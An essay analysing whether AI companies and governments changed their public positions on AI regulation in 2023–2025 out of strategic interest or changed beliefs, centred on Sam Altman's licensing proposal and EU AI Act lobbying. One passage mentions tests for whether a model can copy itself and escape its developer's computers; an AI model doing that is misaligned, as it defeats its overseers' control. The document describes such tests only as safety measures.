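# How AI companies and governments changed what they said about AI risk as regulation came closer, 2023–2025

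## Two explanations and how to tell them apart

Between 2023 and 2025, the leading AI companies and several governments changed what they said publicly about the dangers of AI and laws to contain them. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency "that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" (Fox News, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*). In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not about AI safety (Roll Call, *Remarks*, 2025). In May 2025, Senator Ted Cruz asked Altman in the Senate how much harm a European-style system of prior government approval would do, and Altman answered that it "would be disastrous" (Lima-Strong, *Transcript*, 2025).

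The two most obvious explanations are strategic repositioning and changed beliefs. In strategic repositioning, a speaker changes its public statements because its interests have changed, while its view of the danger has not. In changed beliefs, the speaker has revised its view of the danger, or of which rules work. The danger that matters most here is catastrophic risk, meaning mass casualties, comparable large-scale damage or loss of human control over AI. People worry mainly about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

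The case for repositioning starts from regulatory stakes, meaning how likely a binding rule is to take effect and how much it would burden the speaker. When Altman proposed licensing, Fortune (2023) reported "no immediate sign" that Congress would write sweeping AI rules. A firm could therefore ask for licensing with little risk of getting it. If it withdrew the request once real bills appeared, it may never have wanted the rule, but several other explanations would also fit both statements.

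### Three other possibilities

A government's position can change because different people are speaking for it. The United States took one line on AI under President Biden and another under President Trump, but Vance had never held Biden's view, so he did not change his mind. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, treats the change of administration as a major cause of the wider shift, alongside competition with China, industry pressure and growing evidence that AI is profitable and useful. An election that brings in a new administration changes both the beliefs and the interests of those in office, so it doesn't always make sense to ask whether "the government" changed its mind.

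A change of audience may also explain the change in message. *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (Tech Brew, 2025) notes that Altman gave his second message "with another political party in power", and *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could 'slow down' U.S.* (Goldman, 2025) describes the senators as largely friendly and deferential. The 2023 hearing was about oversight and the 2025 hearing was about winning a race with China, so some difference in his answers is to be expected. *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, by the blogger thezvi, collects reactions to the reversal, including one commentator's guess that Altman was representing his business and trying to "fit in with the vibes". That guess combines two explanations that should be kept separate, since a speaker can adapt to an audience even if what a rule would cost his business has not changed.

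Finally, a speaker may fear the danger as much as before but now prefer a different rule. This overlaps with changed beliefs when the speaker has learned that the first rule would work badly. But a firm that thought licensing best in 2023 might back a disclosure law in 2025 simply because lawmakers were considering disclosure and not licensing. Licensing also covers a range of schemes, including permits to build or release models above a set threshold and pre-release approval, in which the government clears each model. A person can consistently support permits and oppose pre-release approval.

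### What cheap talk can convey

A request for regulation costs almost nothing to make. Economists call such statements cheap talk, which *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (Farrell, 1987) defines as costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable communication. Such a statement may be true, but saying the opposite would have cost the speaker no more.

The standard model comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). A sender knows something that a receiver does not, such as how dangerous a technology is. The sender sends a message, and the receiver then chooses an action that affects them both, though they want somewhat different actions. Crawford and Sobel showed that in equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, the sender divides the possible facts into ranges and reveals only which range contains the truth. Under further assumptions,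 the receiver does better when the two sides' preferences are closer.

A numerical example shows why exact reports stop being credible. Suppose danger runs from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely beforehand. The government wants rules exactly as strict as the danger warrants, the firm wants them 0.1 less strict, and each is worse off the further the rules are from what it wants. If the government took exact figures at face value, a firm that knew the danger to be 0.6 would report 0.5. The government would learn to add the 0.1 back, the firm would lower its figure further, and exact figures would soon carry no information. But the firm can still credibly say "above 0.7" or "below 0.7", and the government then sets strictness at the middle of the reported range, 0.85 or 0.35. A firm that knows the danger to be exactly 0.7 wants a strictness of 0.6, which is 0.25 from either setting, so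 either report suits it equally. If the danger is above or below 0.7, the firm does better by reporting truthfully. Once the gap in preferences reaches 0.25, even this two-way report carries no information, and the government should ignore whatever the firm says.

According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, full honesty is a possible equilibrium when two sides have common interests, but when their interests are directly opposed, every equilibrium leaves both no better off than "babbling", in which messages carry no information. Most dealings between a regulator and a firm fall somewhere between these extremes. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) rejects both the view that talk generally leads to efficient outcomes and the view that it is never credible. So when Altman told senators in 2023 that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong" (Tech Policy Press, *Transcript*),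 he may have given them true and useful information about the danger but very little about how strict a law OpenAI would accept.

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum from cheap talk to verifiable disclosure. Under verifiable disclosure, a speaker can withhold facts but cannot lie about them. Real testimony is not pure cheap talk, because a chief executive who lies to Congress about a fact risks prosecution. But the statements at issue are those in which he forecasts a danger or says which agency he would like, and nobody can check whether he is sincere.

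### A worked example

The numbers that follow are an illustration made for this text, not estimates of any firm's position. Suppose a firm gains *b* from asking for a rule, whatever happens next: goodwill, press coverage, access to officials. Its support decides the outcome with probability *q*. The rule, if it comes, is worth *v* to the firm and costs it *c*. Asking then pays if

*b* + *q*(*v* − *c*) > 0.

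The table shows what two firms gain by asking for the rule when *b* = 2 and *c* = 10, first when a firm's support hardly matters and then when it may well decide the vote. One firm thinks the danger is grave and values the rule at 12. The other values it at 4.

| Value of the rule to the firm | *q* = 0.1 | *q* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| *v* = 12 | 2.2 | 3 |
| *v* = 4 | 1.4 | −1 |

While the stakes are low, both firms ask for the rule, so an observer cannot tell them apart. When *q* rises to 0.5, the firm with *v* = 4 stops asking, because *q* has passed that firm's threshold of *b*/(*c* − *v*), which is one third. The firm's view of the danger has not changed, but the higher stakes have revealed it.

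Take a firm that began at *v* = 12 and sincerely came to think the rule much less useful, so that its *v* fell to 4. At *q* = 0.1 it still gains 1.4 by asking, so it has no reason to announce its change of mind. It announces the change when *q* rises, on the same day as the firm that never cared. Repositioning would lead us to expect a reversal that coincides with a serious bill, but changed beliefs can also produce one, so timing alone cannot distinguish the two explanations.

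The audience affects the result through *b*. A firm may lose goodwill by asking for a rule before a committee whose chairman regards safety rules as a gift to China. If *b* is −2 and *q* is 0.1, even the firm with *v* = 12 loses 1.8 by asking, so it keeps quiet about a rule it wants. This case deserves more attention than it usually gets, because a federal approval system was hardly a threat in May 2025. Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat, said at the hearing that he did not think anybody, even on his side, was proposing one. Cruz's question tied the idea to the EU and to a California bill, so the witnesses may have had other legislatures in mind. Still, it is too quick to explain that day's Senate testimony by saying that the stakes had risen.

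Steady support is also ambiguous, because the value *v* includes any advantage over rivals. A rule that costs a large developer 10 may put a small one out of business. A firm could reach *v* = 12 with 3 for a safer world and 9 for having fewer competitors. Critics of licensing had this in mind when they warned of regulatory capture, in which rules serve the regulated industry, or some firms in it, instead of the public. A firm that backs a strict rule to the end has shown that the rule is worth the cost to the firm, but its reason may have little to do with fear of the danger.

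### Six tests

The words and their timing leave much open, so other evidence is needed. Six tests help: the order of dates, whether the speaker disputes the danger or the rule, whether private statements match public ones, whether the speaker takes actions that require a sacrifice, whether speakers with different exposure say different things, and whether positions reverse when the stakes or the evidence change. The economics of cheap talk supports some of these tests. *Cheap Talk* (2018), an entry in *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, recommends that a decision maker who faces a biased expert communicate at greater length, consult additional experts, or write a contract.

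The order of events is most useful for ruling explanations out. France proposed extending the EU's AI Act to general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models usable for many tasks. About 18 months later, in late 2023, it joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for them. Trump won his second election a year after that, so, as Kraus points out, his victory cannot explain France's change of position. An explanation that fits the dates may still be wrong, because evidence, money and politics often changed in the same months.

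A speaker who has stopped believing in the danger should at some point say so, while one who has merely changed position can attack the rule without disputing the danger. In 2025 Altman told Schatz that self-regulation was not enough, but that he had grown "more afraid" that policy could go too far. He was claiming to have changed his mind about rules. Goldman noted an absence of references to AI safety in his testimony, but the written version, *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025), contains the sentence "AGI's full potential won't be realized unless it's safe" and warns of "new risk areas". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do complex work at human level in many fields.) Vance mocked "hand-wringing about safety" in Paris, but Hodges's *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (2025) quotes him as adding that this did not mean that all safety concerns "go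 out the window". This test can show that a speaker still professes the old fear, but not whether a change of mind about a rule is honest or just convenient.

**Public and private statements.** If a company warns the public of catastrophe while its lobbyists tell legislators that the danger is remote, repositioning becomes much more plausible. If internal messages show the same doubts that executives later voiced in public, a change of belief becomes more plausible. Outsiders mostly get such documents through leaks, lawsuits and records requests, which favour the embarrassing ones. Older statements can partly substitute for them. Even in 2023, a year of alarm about AI, Altman described the danger more mildly to senators than he had elsewhere. At that year's hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal read out Altman's earlier remark that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat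 to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal suggested that he might have meant jobs, and Altman talked about jobs. He spoke of "significant harm to the world" only after another witness, Gary Marcus, pointed out that he had not named his worst fear.

**Actions that require a firm to give something up** include delaying a product, paying for outside testing, and accepting a duty that a court can enforce. A promise becomes evidence only when the firm has to keep it. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, twenty companies committed to publish safety frameworks, which are their own policies on which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. Eight had not done so, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Publishing a policy is inexpensive, so the failures are more informative than the successes. Vague promises are also hard to break. *Do AI Companies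 Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scores firms on pledges they made in 2023. One pledge commits them only "generally to empowering trust and safety teams", so the scorers had to look for a team that a company names and empowers. Staffing is another clue. Goldman reported that by mid-2024 half of the OpenAI employees who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left the company. Their departure fits a firm that had lowered its estimate of the danger equally as well as one that had kept its estimate but changed its priorities.

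**Different exposure.** Everyone in the industry sees roughly the same research, so if speakers' statements vary with how much a rule would burden them, self-interest is probably part of the reason. Senator Maria Cantwell asked the four witnesses at the May 2025 hearing whether the country needed the National Institute of Standards and Technology to set AI standards. The heads of AMD, which makes chips, and CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, said yes, as did Brad Smith of Microsoft. Altman, whose models such standards would cover, said "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." Exposure could explain why Altman disagreed with the heads of AMD and CoreWeave, but Smith agreed with them even though Microsoft also sells AI models. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a review of public statements by the world's largest companies, estimates that 62% of the top thousand acknowledge no AI risks,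 while developers of general-purpose AI, which have the most to lose from AI laws, acknowledge the most. This does not show that exposure makes firms candid, because those developers also know the most about the risks, and the review covers harms such as discrimination and fraud as well as catastrophe.

If a speaker follows interests, their support for a rule should weaken as the rule gets closer and recover as it becomes less likely. If they follow evidence, their position should change with the evidence, whatever happens to the bills. Cases where the two explanations predict different behavior are informative but rare. In September 2026, after the US government had reviewed OpenAI's new model Astra, Axios quoted Altman as saying that close work with government safety institutes would "become more important" as models grew more capable (*Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI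 advances*, 2026). He gave new evidence as his reason, which fits the explanation that his beliefs changed. But the review was voluntary, and a firm gives up little by praising a voluntary process.

All six tests need a calendar of what governments were doing when each statement came.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | Leading AI companies give the White House voluntary safety commitments |
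| October 2023 | President Biden signs Executive Order 14110, with reporting duties for developers of the largest models |
| November 2023 | Governments discuss catastrophic risk at the Bletchley Park summit; the US launches an AI Safety Institute |
| December 2023 | EU negotiators agree on the AI Act, including duties for general-purpose AI models |
| May 2024 | Companies promise at the Seoul summit to publish safety frameworks |
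| August 2024 | The EU AI Act enters into force, with most duties to follow later |
| September 2024 | Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoes SB 1047, a safety bill for frontier models |
| January 2025 | President Trump revokes Order 14110 and signs Order 14179, on removing barriers to American AI |
| February 2025 | The Paris summit stresses opportunity; the US and Britain decline to sign its statement |
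| July 2025 | The US Senate strikes a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill |
| August 2025 | The EU's duties for general-purpose AI models begin to apply |
| September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53, a transparency law for frontier developers |
| December 2025 | Trump signs an order against state AI laws; Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signs the RAISE Act, a safety law for frontier models |

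## The licensing proposal, from 2023 to 2025

### What Altman asked for in May 2023

Altman made his proposal at a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing on 16 May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the three witnesses for two or three specific rules they would make if they were "queen or king for a day". Altman proposed three. First, a new agency would license the most capable AI efforts and could also, as Fox News quoted him, "take that license away". Second, the government would set safety standards built on tests for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape from its developer's computers. A model would have to pass specific tests before its developer could deploy it, a requirement the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette listed among his proposals at the time. Third, independent experts would have to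 audit the companies.

Altman's written testimony had been more cautious. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) asked the government to "consider a combination of licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above "a crucial threshold of capabilities". Registration is a much lighter duty than licensing, because a developer only has to tell the government about its model. He also wanted companies to test models internally and externally before release and to publish the results. He proposed that the government bring together a broad range of experts to write and update safety standards. He raised the possibility of intergovernmental oversight but did not ask for a new American agency.

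During questioning, Senator Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, noted that building a nuclear power plant requires a licence from a regulator and asked whether AI tools should need one too. "We've been calling for this," Altman replied, according to Tech Policy Press's transcript. Graham then suggested an agency "more nimble and smarter than Congress", and Altman said OpenAI would be enthusiastic. When Graham added that the power to withdraw a licence could put a company out of business, Altman agreed that an agency should clearly have that power. Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large corporations ever coming before the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them".

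The strongest version of the proposal was partly Graham's idea and partly an answer to a hypothetical question from Kennedy. People usually quote that answer rather than the written testimony, which makes the contrast with 2025 look somewhat sharper than it was. But the written testimony did call for licences, or at least registration, and it called AI regulation "essential".

### Who would have needed a licence

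GeekWire (2023) reported that Altman wanted oversight to focus heavily on the few companies able to train and deploy the largest language models, including OpenAI and its partner Microsoft. He did not want every developer to need a permit.

Altman set out the exemption more fully six days after the hearing in *Governance of superintelligence*, an OpenAI post he wrote with his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. They proposed an international authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites. For efforts above a threshold of capability or computing power, the authority could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance and restrict deployment. Companies and open-source projects below the threshold would not need licences or audits, which the founders called burdensome. They also thought the risks of the systems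 then in use were roughly in line with those of other internet technologies.

The exemption weakens the charge of regulatory capture, because a licence that small developers do not need cannot drive them out of business. It could still protect OpenAI from a competitor about to cross the threshold, the kind it had most reason to fear. The exemption also kept the immediate burden on OpenAI low. If the rules were meant for systems much more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, Altman was asking for rules that would not affect the company for some years, if ever.

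### IBM against, Microsoft for

Graham asked IBM's witness, chief privacy and trust officer Christina Montgomery, whether the United States should have a new agency, and she said, "I don't think so". PBS reported that she disagreed with the AI-focused regulator that Altman and Gary Marcus wanted. She was less firm on licences, saying that some tools might "potentially" need them. IBM favoured what it called precision regulation, which would regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses. Montgomery argued that existing regulators already had authority in their own fields and that Congress should not delay action on present risks. Senator Christopher Coons objected that those regulators lacked money and many of the necessary powers, and she agreed.

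IBM's witness rejected an AI agency in front of the same subcommittee and met nothing worse than Graham's disbelief, so Altman was not simply saying what any witness had to say. But IBM mainly served other businesses and did not offer a mass-market chatbot like ChatGPT. The two companies' different commercial positions could explain their disagreement, so we can't infer from it which of them was more worried about the danger.

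Microsoft sided with OpenAI. On 25 May 2023 it published *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*, which proposed a new agency and licences for highly capable models. It went further than Altman by also proposing licences for the data centres where developers train and run such models. A licensed developer would notify the government of large training runs, assess the risks and test the model extensively before release. Microsoft's support was hardly independent, because it was a major investor in OpenAI and supplied its computing power.

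Some members of Congress supported the idea, but no bill was close to passing. Pillsbury, a law firm, listed Durbin, Graham, Peter Welch and Cory Booker among the senators who supported a federal AI agency at the May hearing. In September 2023 the leaders of the subcommittee, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, published a bipartisan framework for legislation that began with a licensing regime under an independent oversight body. Brad Smith of Microsoft testified at their hearing on 12 September and again supported licences for advanced models and an independent agency. According to Tech Policy Press, the first of Senator Chuck Schumer's AI Insight Forums, where senators heard from technology executives and other experts, was the next day.

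Federal licensing probably had its best chance that autumn, and Microsoft did not withdraw its support. If the company had backed licensing only because it seemed unlikely to happen, it would have had reason to start hedging then. This is weak evidence that its support was sincere, though, because the framework was still far from becoming law. Congress did not enact it, and President Biden's executive order of October 2023 did not require permits.

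### Two statements in 2024

Altman next set out his policy views at length in *Who will control the future of AI?*, published in the *Washington Post* on 25 July 2024. He described a choice between democratic AI, led by the United States and its allies, and authoritarian AI. To achieve the democratic form, he wanted better protection against theft of the technology, far more data centres and power plants, a diplomatic policy on matters such as export controls, and new international institutions to set norms for safety and use.

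The article did not propose domestic licences, and it kept the international half of the 2023 plan only in a weaker form. Altman recalled his suggestion of a body like the IAEA but now treated it as one of several possible models. Others included a network of national AI safety institutes and a body like ICANN, the nonprofit organisation that coordinates internet domain names and has no power to inspect laboratories or stop deployments.

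Altman did not say that he had changed his mind about licences, and he may have left them out simply because the article was short and about competition with China. No federal licensing law was close to passing at the time. By Senator Maria Cantwell's count, the Senate Commerce Committee passed seven bills that year, including one on AI standards, but she later complained that they had stalled in the final weeks of the session. California was considering SB 1047, which OpenAI opposed in a letter the following month. If the prospect of regulation explains Altman's silence on licences, the pressure came from California rather than Congress.

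Altman published his essay *The Intelligence Age* on 23 September 2024, six days before Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047. He wrote that superintelligence might arrive in "a few thousand days". He acknowledged that AI would have downsides, including disruption to jobs, but called for more chips and energy. Without them, he warned, AI would become a scarce resource that people fought wars over and that mostly served the rich. He treated the prospect of superintelligence as a reason to build faster and proposed no regulation, whereas *Governance of superintelligence* had used it sixteen months earlier to argue for inspections and limits on deployment.

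### The hearing of 8 May 2025

When Altman returned to the Senate, the pending proposals were modest. Senator Ted Cruz, who chaired the hearing, said he would soon introduce a bill for a "regulatory sandbox", a scheme that lets companies try out products with some rules relaxed. Senator Amy Klobuchar had a bill with Senator John Thune to set basic guardrails for the riskiest civilian uses. The day before, Senator Ben Ray Luján had reintroduced a bill to improve the government's ability to test AI. No senator asked Altman about his 2023 proposal.

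Cruz warned that "standards" was often a code word for regulation. He called SB 1047 "a California DMV for AI model registration", a reference to the department that registers cars. Then he asked how harmful it would be to winning the race for AI if America went "down the road of the EU" and created "a heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI". Altman replied, "I think that would be disastrous."

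Little of his explanation was about approval. In the transcript that Lima-Strong published, he talked about American companies losing ground if they could not train on as much data as foreign rivals, build enough infrastructure or offer the products people wanted. He was "nervous about standards being set too early". He thought industry should work out the standards first, and a government body could then adopt them. He didn't mention tests for dangerous capabilities.

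Senator Eric Schmitt asked Altman what had gone wrong in Europe. Altman described a running joke at OpenAI about announcing a great new product that was "not available in the EU", because of the "long process before a model can go out". He expected some regulations to keep safe and robust services from users for months. That is a coherent objection to pre-release approval, but in 2023 he had proposed tests that a model must pass before release. He had also told senators, with some pride, that OpenAI spent more than six months evaluating GPT-4 before releasing it.

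Smith agreed with Altman and warned against "pre-approval requirements, including at state levels". But at the end of the hearing he said it would help the industry if the federal government led on "product safety and pre-release reviews". He did not explain how a review would differ from an approval. Presumably a review would let the government examine a model and report what it found, but not block its release. Smith had also told Senator John Hickenlooper that a joint Microsoft and OpenAI deployment safety board decides whether a model is safe to deploy. So both companies accepted that somebody should approve a frontier model before its release, but in 2025 they did not want the government to do it.

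Altman did support some regulation. He agreed with Klobuchar that a risk-based approach made sense, and he told Senator Cynthia Lummis that he wanted "one federal framework that is light touch" instead of fifty sets of state rules. He called outside testing a critical part of OpenAI's process. He answered "Absolutely" when Klobuchar said that people needed some enforceable protection against deepfakes, such as a right to damages.

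In his 2025 written testimony, Altman warned briefly about new risks, then said that OpenAI tested its models relentlessly and led the industry in transparency. He proposed no licence, registration, agency or audit. Most of the document is about the benefits of AI and the infrastructure it needs. In 2023 he had claimed that the benefits of the tools OpenAI had already deployed "vastly outweigh the risks"; now he claimed that the good from AGI, which did not yet exist, would outweigh the bad "by orders of magnitude".

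### Is licensing the same as prior approval?

Fortune (2025) called Altman's testimony "worlds away" from his earlier appearance. thezvi accused him of "opposing all meaningful regulation". People usually cite the word "disastrous" as evidence of a change, but whether it contradicts the 2023 proposal depends on what each kind of rule would have required.

A government can license a company much as it licenses a driver. It checks the company once and can later revoke the licence, but it doesn't approve each product. Under prior approval, a company needs permission for each product, as drug makers do for medicines. At the 2023 hearing, Marcus explicitly asked for a safety review like the Food and Drug Administration's before any wide deployment. Altman answered Kennedy immediately after Marcus and did not endorse that idea.

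Altman's proposal was close to pre-release approval. His written testimony attached the licensing or registration requirement to the "development and release of AI models", so it would have covered products as well as companies. He told Kennedy that a model should have to pass tests before deployment and that an agency should ensure compliance with the standards. Under such a rule, a company could not lawfully release a model that failed, so whoever graded the tests could block a release. This would amount to pre-release approval if the agency graded the tests, but not if the company or an outside auditor graded them and the agency stepped in only to punish cheating. Altman never said which arrangement he meant.

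A second defence of Altman is that Cruz asked about a "heavy-handed" process on the European model, and hardly anyone would endorse a heavy-handed process. Cruz also described Europe poorly, since the EU's AI Act does not require a government to approve a general-purpose model before release. Altman could have pointed this out, or said that he still favoured a lighter form of licensing. He also did not respond when Cruz mocked registration, which Altman himself had suggested in his 2023 testimony.

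That single answer therefore doesn't prove that he contradicted himself. Everything else he said and wrote for the hearing is better evidence, because it omits or weakens each of the three proposals from 2023.

| Proposal | May 2023 | May 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agency that grants and withdraws licences | Altman proposes it to Kennedy; his written testimony asks for "licensing or registration" | He does not mention it, and wants one light-touch federal framework | Abandoned |
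| Safety standards with dangerous-capability tests | Binding; experts write the standards with the government's help, and models must pass before release | Industry writes the standards first, and a government body may adopt them later | Narrowed |
| Independent audits | A legal requirement | He praises outside testing as part of OpenAI's own process | Kept as a practice, not as a demand for law |

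Altman's position on audits changed subtly. Hickenlooper asked him whether independent evaluations "done voluntarily" could help to validate a company's own tests, and Altman said that they were very important. Nobody asked whether the law should require them, and he did not suggest it. On standards, he had always wanted experts outside government to do much of the work, but now industry would go first and companies would no longer have to pass the tests before release. He was lukewarm when asked about the National Institute of Standards and Technology, whereas in 2023 he had written that OpenAI was studying how to apply the institute's voluntary risk framework to its models.

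The critics are right about the direction of the change, but "all meaningful regulation" slightly overstates it, given what he said about deepfakes. He no longer supported any binding rule aimed at catastrophic risk, but he still told Senator John Fetterman that people would have to approach AI "with humility and some caution".

### Why he might have dropped it

Federal licensing was a smaller threat in May 2025 than in late 2023, so it cannot explain the change. At the hearing, Altman complained instead about dozens of state bills and about delays in Europe, where OpenAI had also lobbied over the AI Act.

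He had not stopped believing in powerful AI, so that does not explain the change either. In 2023 he wanted licences for models more capable than those of the day. In 2025 he wrote that OpenAI was confident of reaching AGI "during President Trump's time in office", which ends in January 2029. By his forecast, the systems he had wanted to license were less than four years away, and the need for an agency had become more urgent. To give up licensing at that point, he must have become less worried about what such systems would do, or less confident that a government could regulate them well.

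Altman gave the second reason. He attributed the greater fear of excessive policy that he admitted to Schatz to having "learned more about how the world works". He gave no example in that answer, though the launch delays in Europe are a plausible one. OpenAI had little experience of AI regulation in May 2023 and much more two years later. Altman may have learned something about regulators from the delays, but late launches also cost OpenAI money. The same experience could have changed his opinion of licensing and made licensing more expensive for his company, and the two effects can't be separated from his testimony.

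Smith's position changed too. He supported licences and an independent agency in September 2023, but in May 2025 he warned against pre-approval, though he still supported a role for federal reviews before release. Microsoft and OpenAI were partners with many of the same interests, and they faced the same new administration, so the shift in both men's positions does little to show that either changed his mind because of evidence.

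## The European Union's rules for general-purpose models

When Sam Altman proposed AI licences to the US Senate in May 2023, the European Union had been writing a binding AI law for two years, and OpenAI had been lobbying over it for almost a year. A binding rule was likely to take effect in the EU but not in the US, so OpenAI's requests to the EU are better evidence of which rules it would accept.

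### How the AI Act came to cover general-purpose models

The European Commission's draft AI Act, proposed in April 2021, sorted AI systems by use. Software that ranked job applicants or marked exams was "high-risk" and subject to heavy obligations, while spam filters were subject to almost none. GPT-3, the OpenAI language model that preceded ChatGPT, could help with any of these tasks, so it fitted no single category.

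The draft then went to the European Parliament and to the Council, where national governments negotiate under a rotating six-month presidency. Slovenia, which held the presidency in late 2021, added an Article 52a on general-purpose systems, according to the Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022). The article placed the duties on whoever gave a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose, so a developer did not come under the Act merely by putting such a system on the market.

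France held the presidency next and moved duties back to the developer. Its text of 13 May 2022, *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (Council of the EU, 2022), deleted Article 52a. A developer whose general-purpose system might be used for high-risk purposes would have to manage the risks, govern its training data, document the system and make it accurate, robust and secure. The developer would check its own compliance, without needing official approval first.

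The French text also contained two exemptions that mattered later. The duties did not apply to a developer that ruled out all high-risk uses in its instructions, unless it had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". Small and medium-sized firms were fully exempt.

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. In June 2023 Parliament adopted a position with separate duties for "foundation models", its name for powerful models trained on large amounts of data. Negotiators agreed on the final Act in December 2023, and it uses the term "general-purpose AI model". Developers of nearly all such models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

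Developers have further duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning models whose advanced capabilities could cause large-scale harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. The law presumes this risk if training the model took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the Commission, test the model (including by attacking it), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but the law does not include the licensing that Altman proposed.

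### What OpenAI asked for in 2022

Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, described documents that TIME obtained from the Commission through freedom of information requests. Three OpenAI employees first met Commission officials in Brussels in June 2022. According to the official record, they were concerned that the Act would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk. A Commission source told Perrigo that officials left the meeting thinking OpenAI feared "overregulation", and that the company "did not tell us what good regulation should look like".

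In September 2022 OpenAI sent officials a seven-page white paper. It wrote, "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," but accepted that customers could use the model in high-risk ways. OpenAI believed it already qualified for the French exemption because it barred or restricted such uses. It objected to the clause on misuse, however, because a company would lose the exemption if it looked for ways people might misuse its system, since it would find some, but would keep the exemption if it never looked.

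This was a fair criticism of the drafting. OpenAI's replacement would have exempted any developer that excluded high-risk uses, periodically assessed the possibility of misuse and took reasonable measures against it. The change would have rewarded careful companies, but it would also have let OpenAI avoid the French duties based on its own assessments.

Three of its other requests match changes that Perrigo found in Parliament's text of June 2023.

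| OpenAI's request in September 2022 | Parliament's text in June 2023 |
|---|---|
| Do not treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default | No such wording; a shorter list of duties for foundation models |
| Drop an amendment making a system high-risk if its text could pass as human | Amendment dropped |
| Narrow the high-risk categories in education and employment | Exemption for systems that only assist human decisions or do not materially affect them |

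OpenAI also wanted to update systems for safety reasons without a new assessment each time. If an update later seemed likely to cause harm, the developer would have to withdraw it and complete an assessment before using it again. In a footnote, OpenAI conceded that the assessment requirement might not apply to it at all, since it mainly supplied general-purpose systems.

The match between OpenAI's requests and the results does not prove that OpenAI caused the changes. Google and Microsoft had also lobbied for lighter duties on general-purpose developers. A group of trade associations, including France's AFNUM, responded to the French proposal in BSA's *A Balanced Approach to General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act*. Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022) records the Biden administration's warning in October 2022 that imposing risk-management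 duties on all general-purpose providers would be "very burdensome" and sometimes impossible. The administration reasoned that a supplier may not know how its customers use the system.

OpenAI told TIME that it had written the White Paper at the request of policymakers and had commented on the draft at the time. A spokesperson said that the Act had since "evolved substantially" and that the company still supported the EU's goal of safe AI and had supported the separate category for foundation models. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, accused the company of asking politicians for regulation, boasting about its safety measures and then refusing to have those measures made a legal minimum.

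### What the dates rule out

OpenAI lobbied privately against a binding rule in 2022, before Altman publicly asked for one. The common account, that the company wanted strict rules in 2023 and later learned that they worked badly, therefore cannot explain this lobbying. OpenAI also continued to criticize the Act after the public appeals began. In May 2023, Altman told reporters in London that he had "a lot" of criticisms of it and that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply. He soon withdrew the threat.

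OpenAI may have become more worried between the White Paper and the Senate hearing, when it released ChatGPT and GPT-4. Its spokesperson hinted at this by mentioning the technology's "advancing capabilities". But Altman had called superhuman AI a threat to humanity's existence well before 2022, so new worries can explain only part of the difference.

A better defence is that the two sets of rules dealt with different dangers. The White Paper was about job descriptions, exam questions and deepfakes. Someone could consider GPT-3 harmless in those uses and still want licences for much more powerful models. In 2023 Altman said he wanted to exempt existing systems. OpenAI's support for a separate foundation-model category also fits this view fairly well.

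Still, OpenAI did not use its 2022 White Paper to ask for the rules it said it wanted in 2023. It wrote that the benefits of AGI would require oversight "beyond industry alone", but it proposed no tests for dangerous capabilities and no licence above a threshold. It supported a quicker way to add new high-risk uses to the law, but otherwise it mostly asked for lighter duties. It also complained that repeated assessments would delay updates, so the company's worry about regulatory delay did not start with what Altman had learned by 2025.

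### France changes sides

On 18 November 2023, France joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for foundation models, eighteen months after it had circulated its own text on general-purpose systems. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* called it a "U-turn". Emmanuel Macron was president of France and Olaf Scholz's coalition governed Germany throughout this period, so a change of government cannot explain either country's position. Italy had changed government in October 2022.

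France's reversal was somewhat less complete than the dates suggest. A Council presidency is supposed to find a compromise between member states, so its text need not match what its own government wants. The French text also justified covering general-purpose systems as a "fair sharing of responsibilities" between the firms that build AI and those that use it, and did not mention catastrophic risk. To change sides, France therefore had to abandon only its earlier view of who should bear the cost of compliance.

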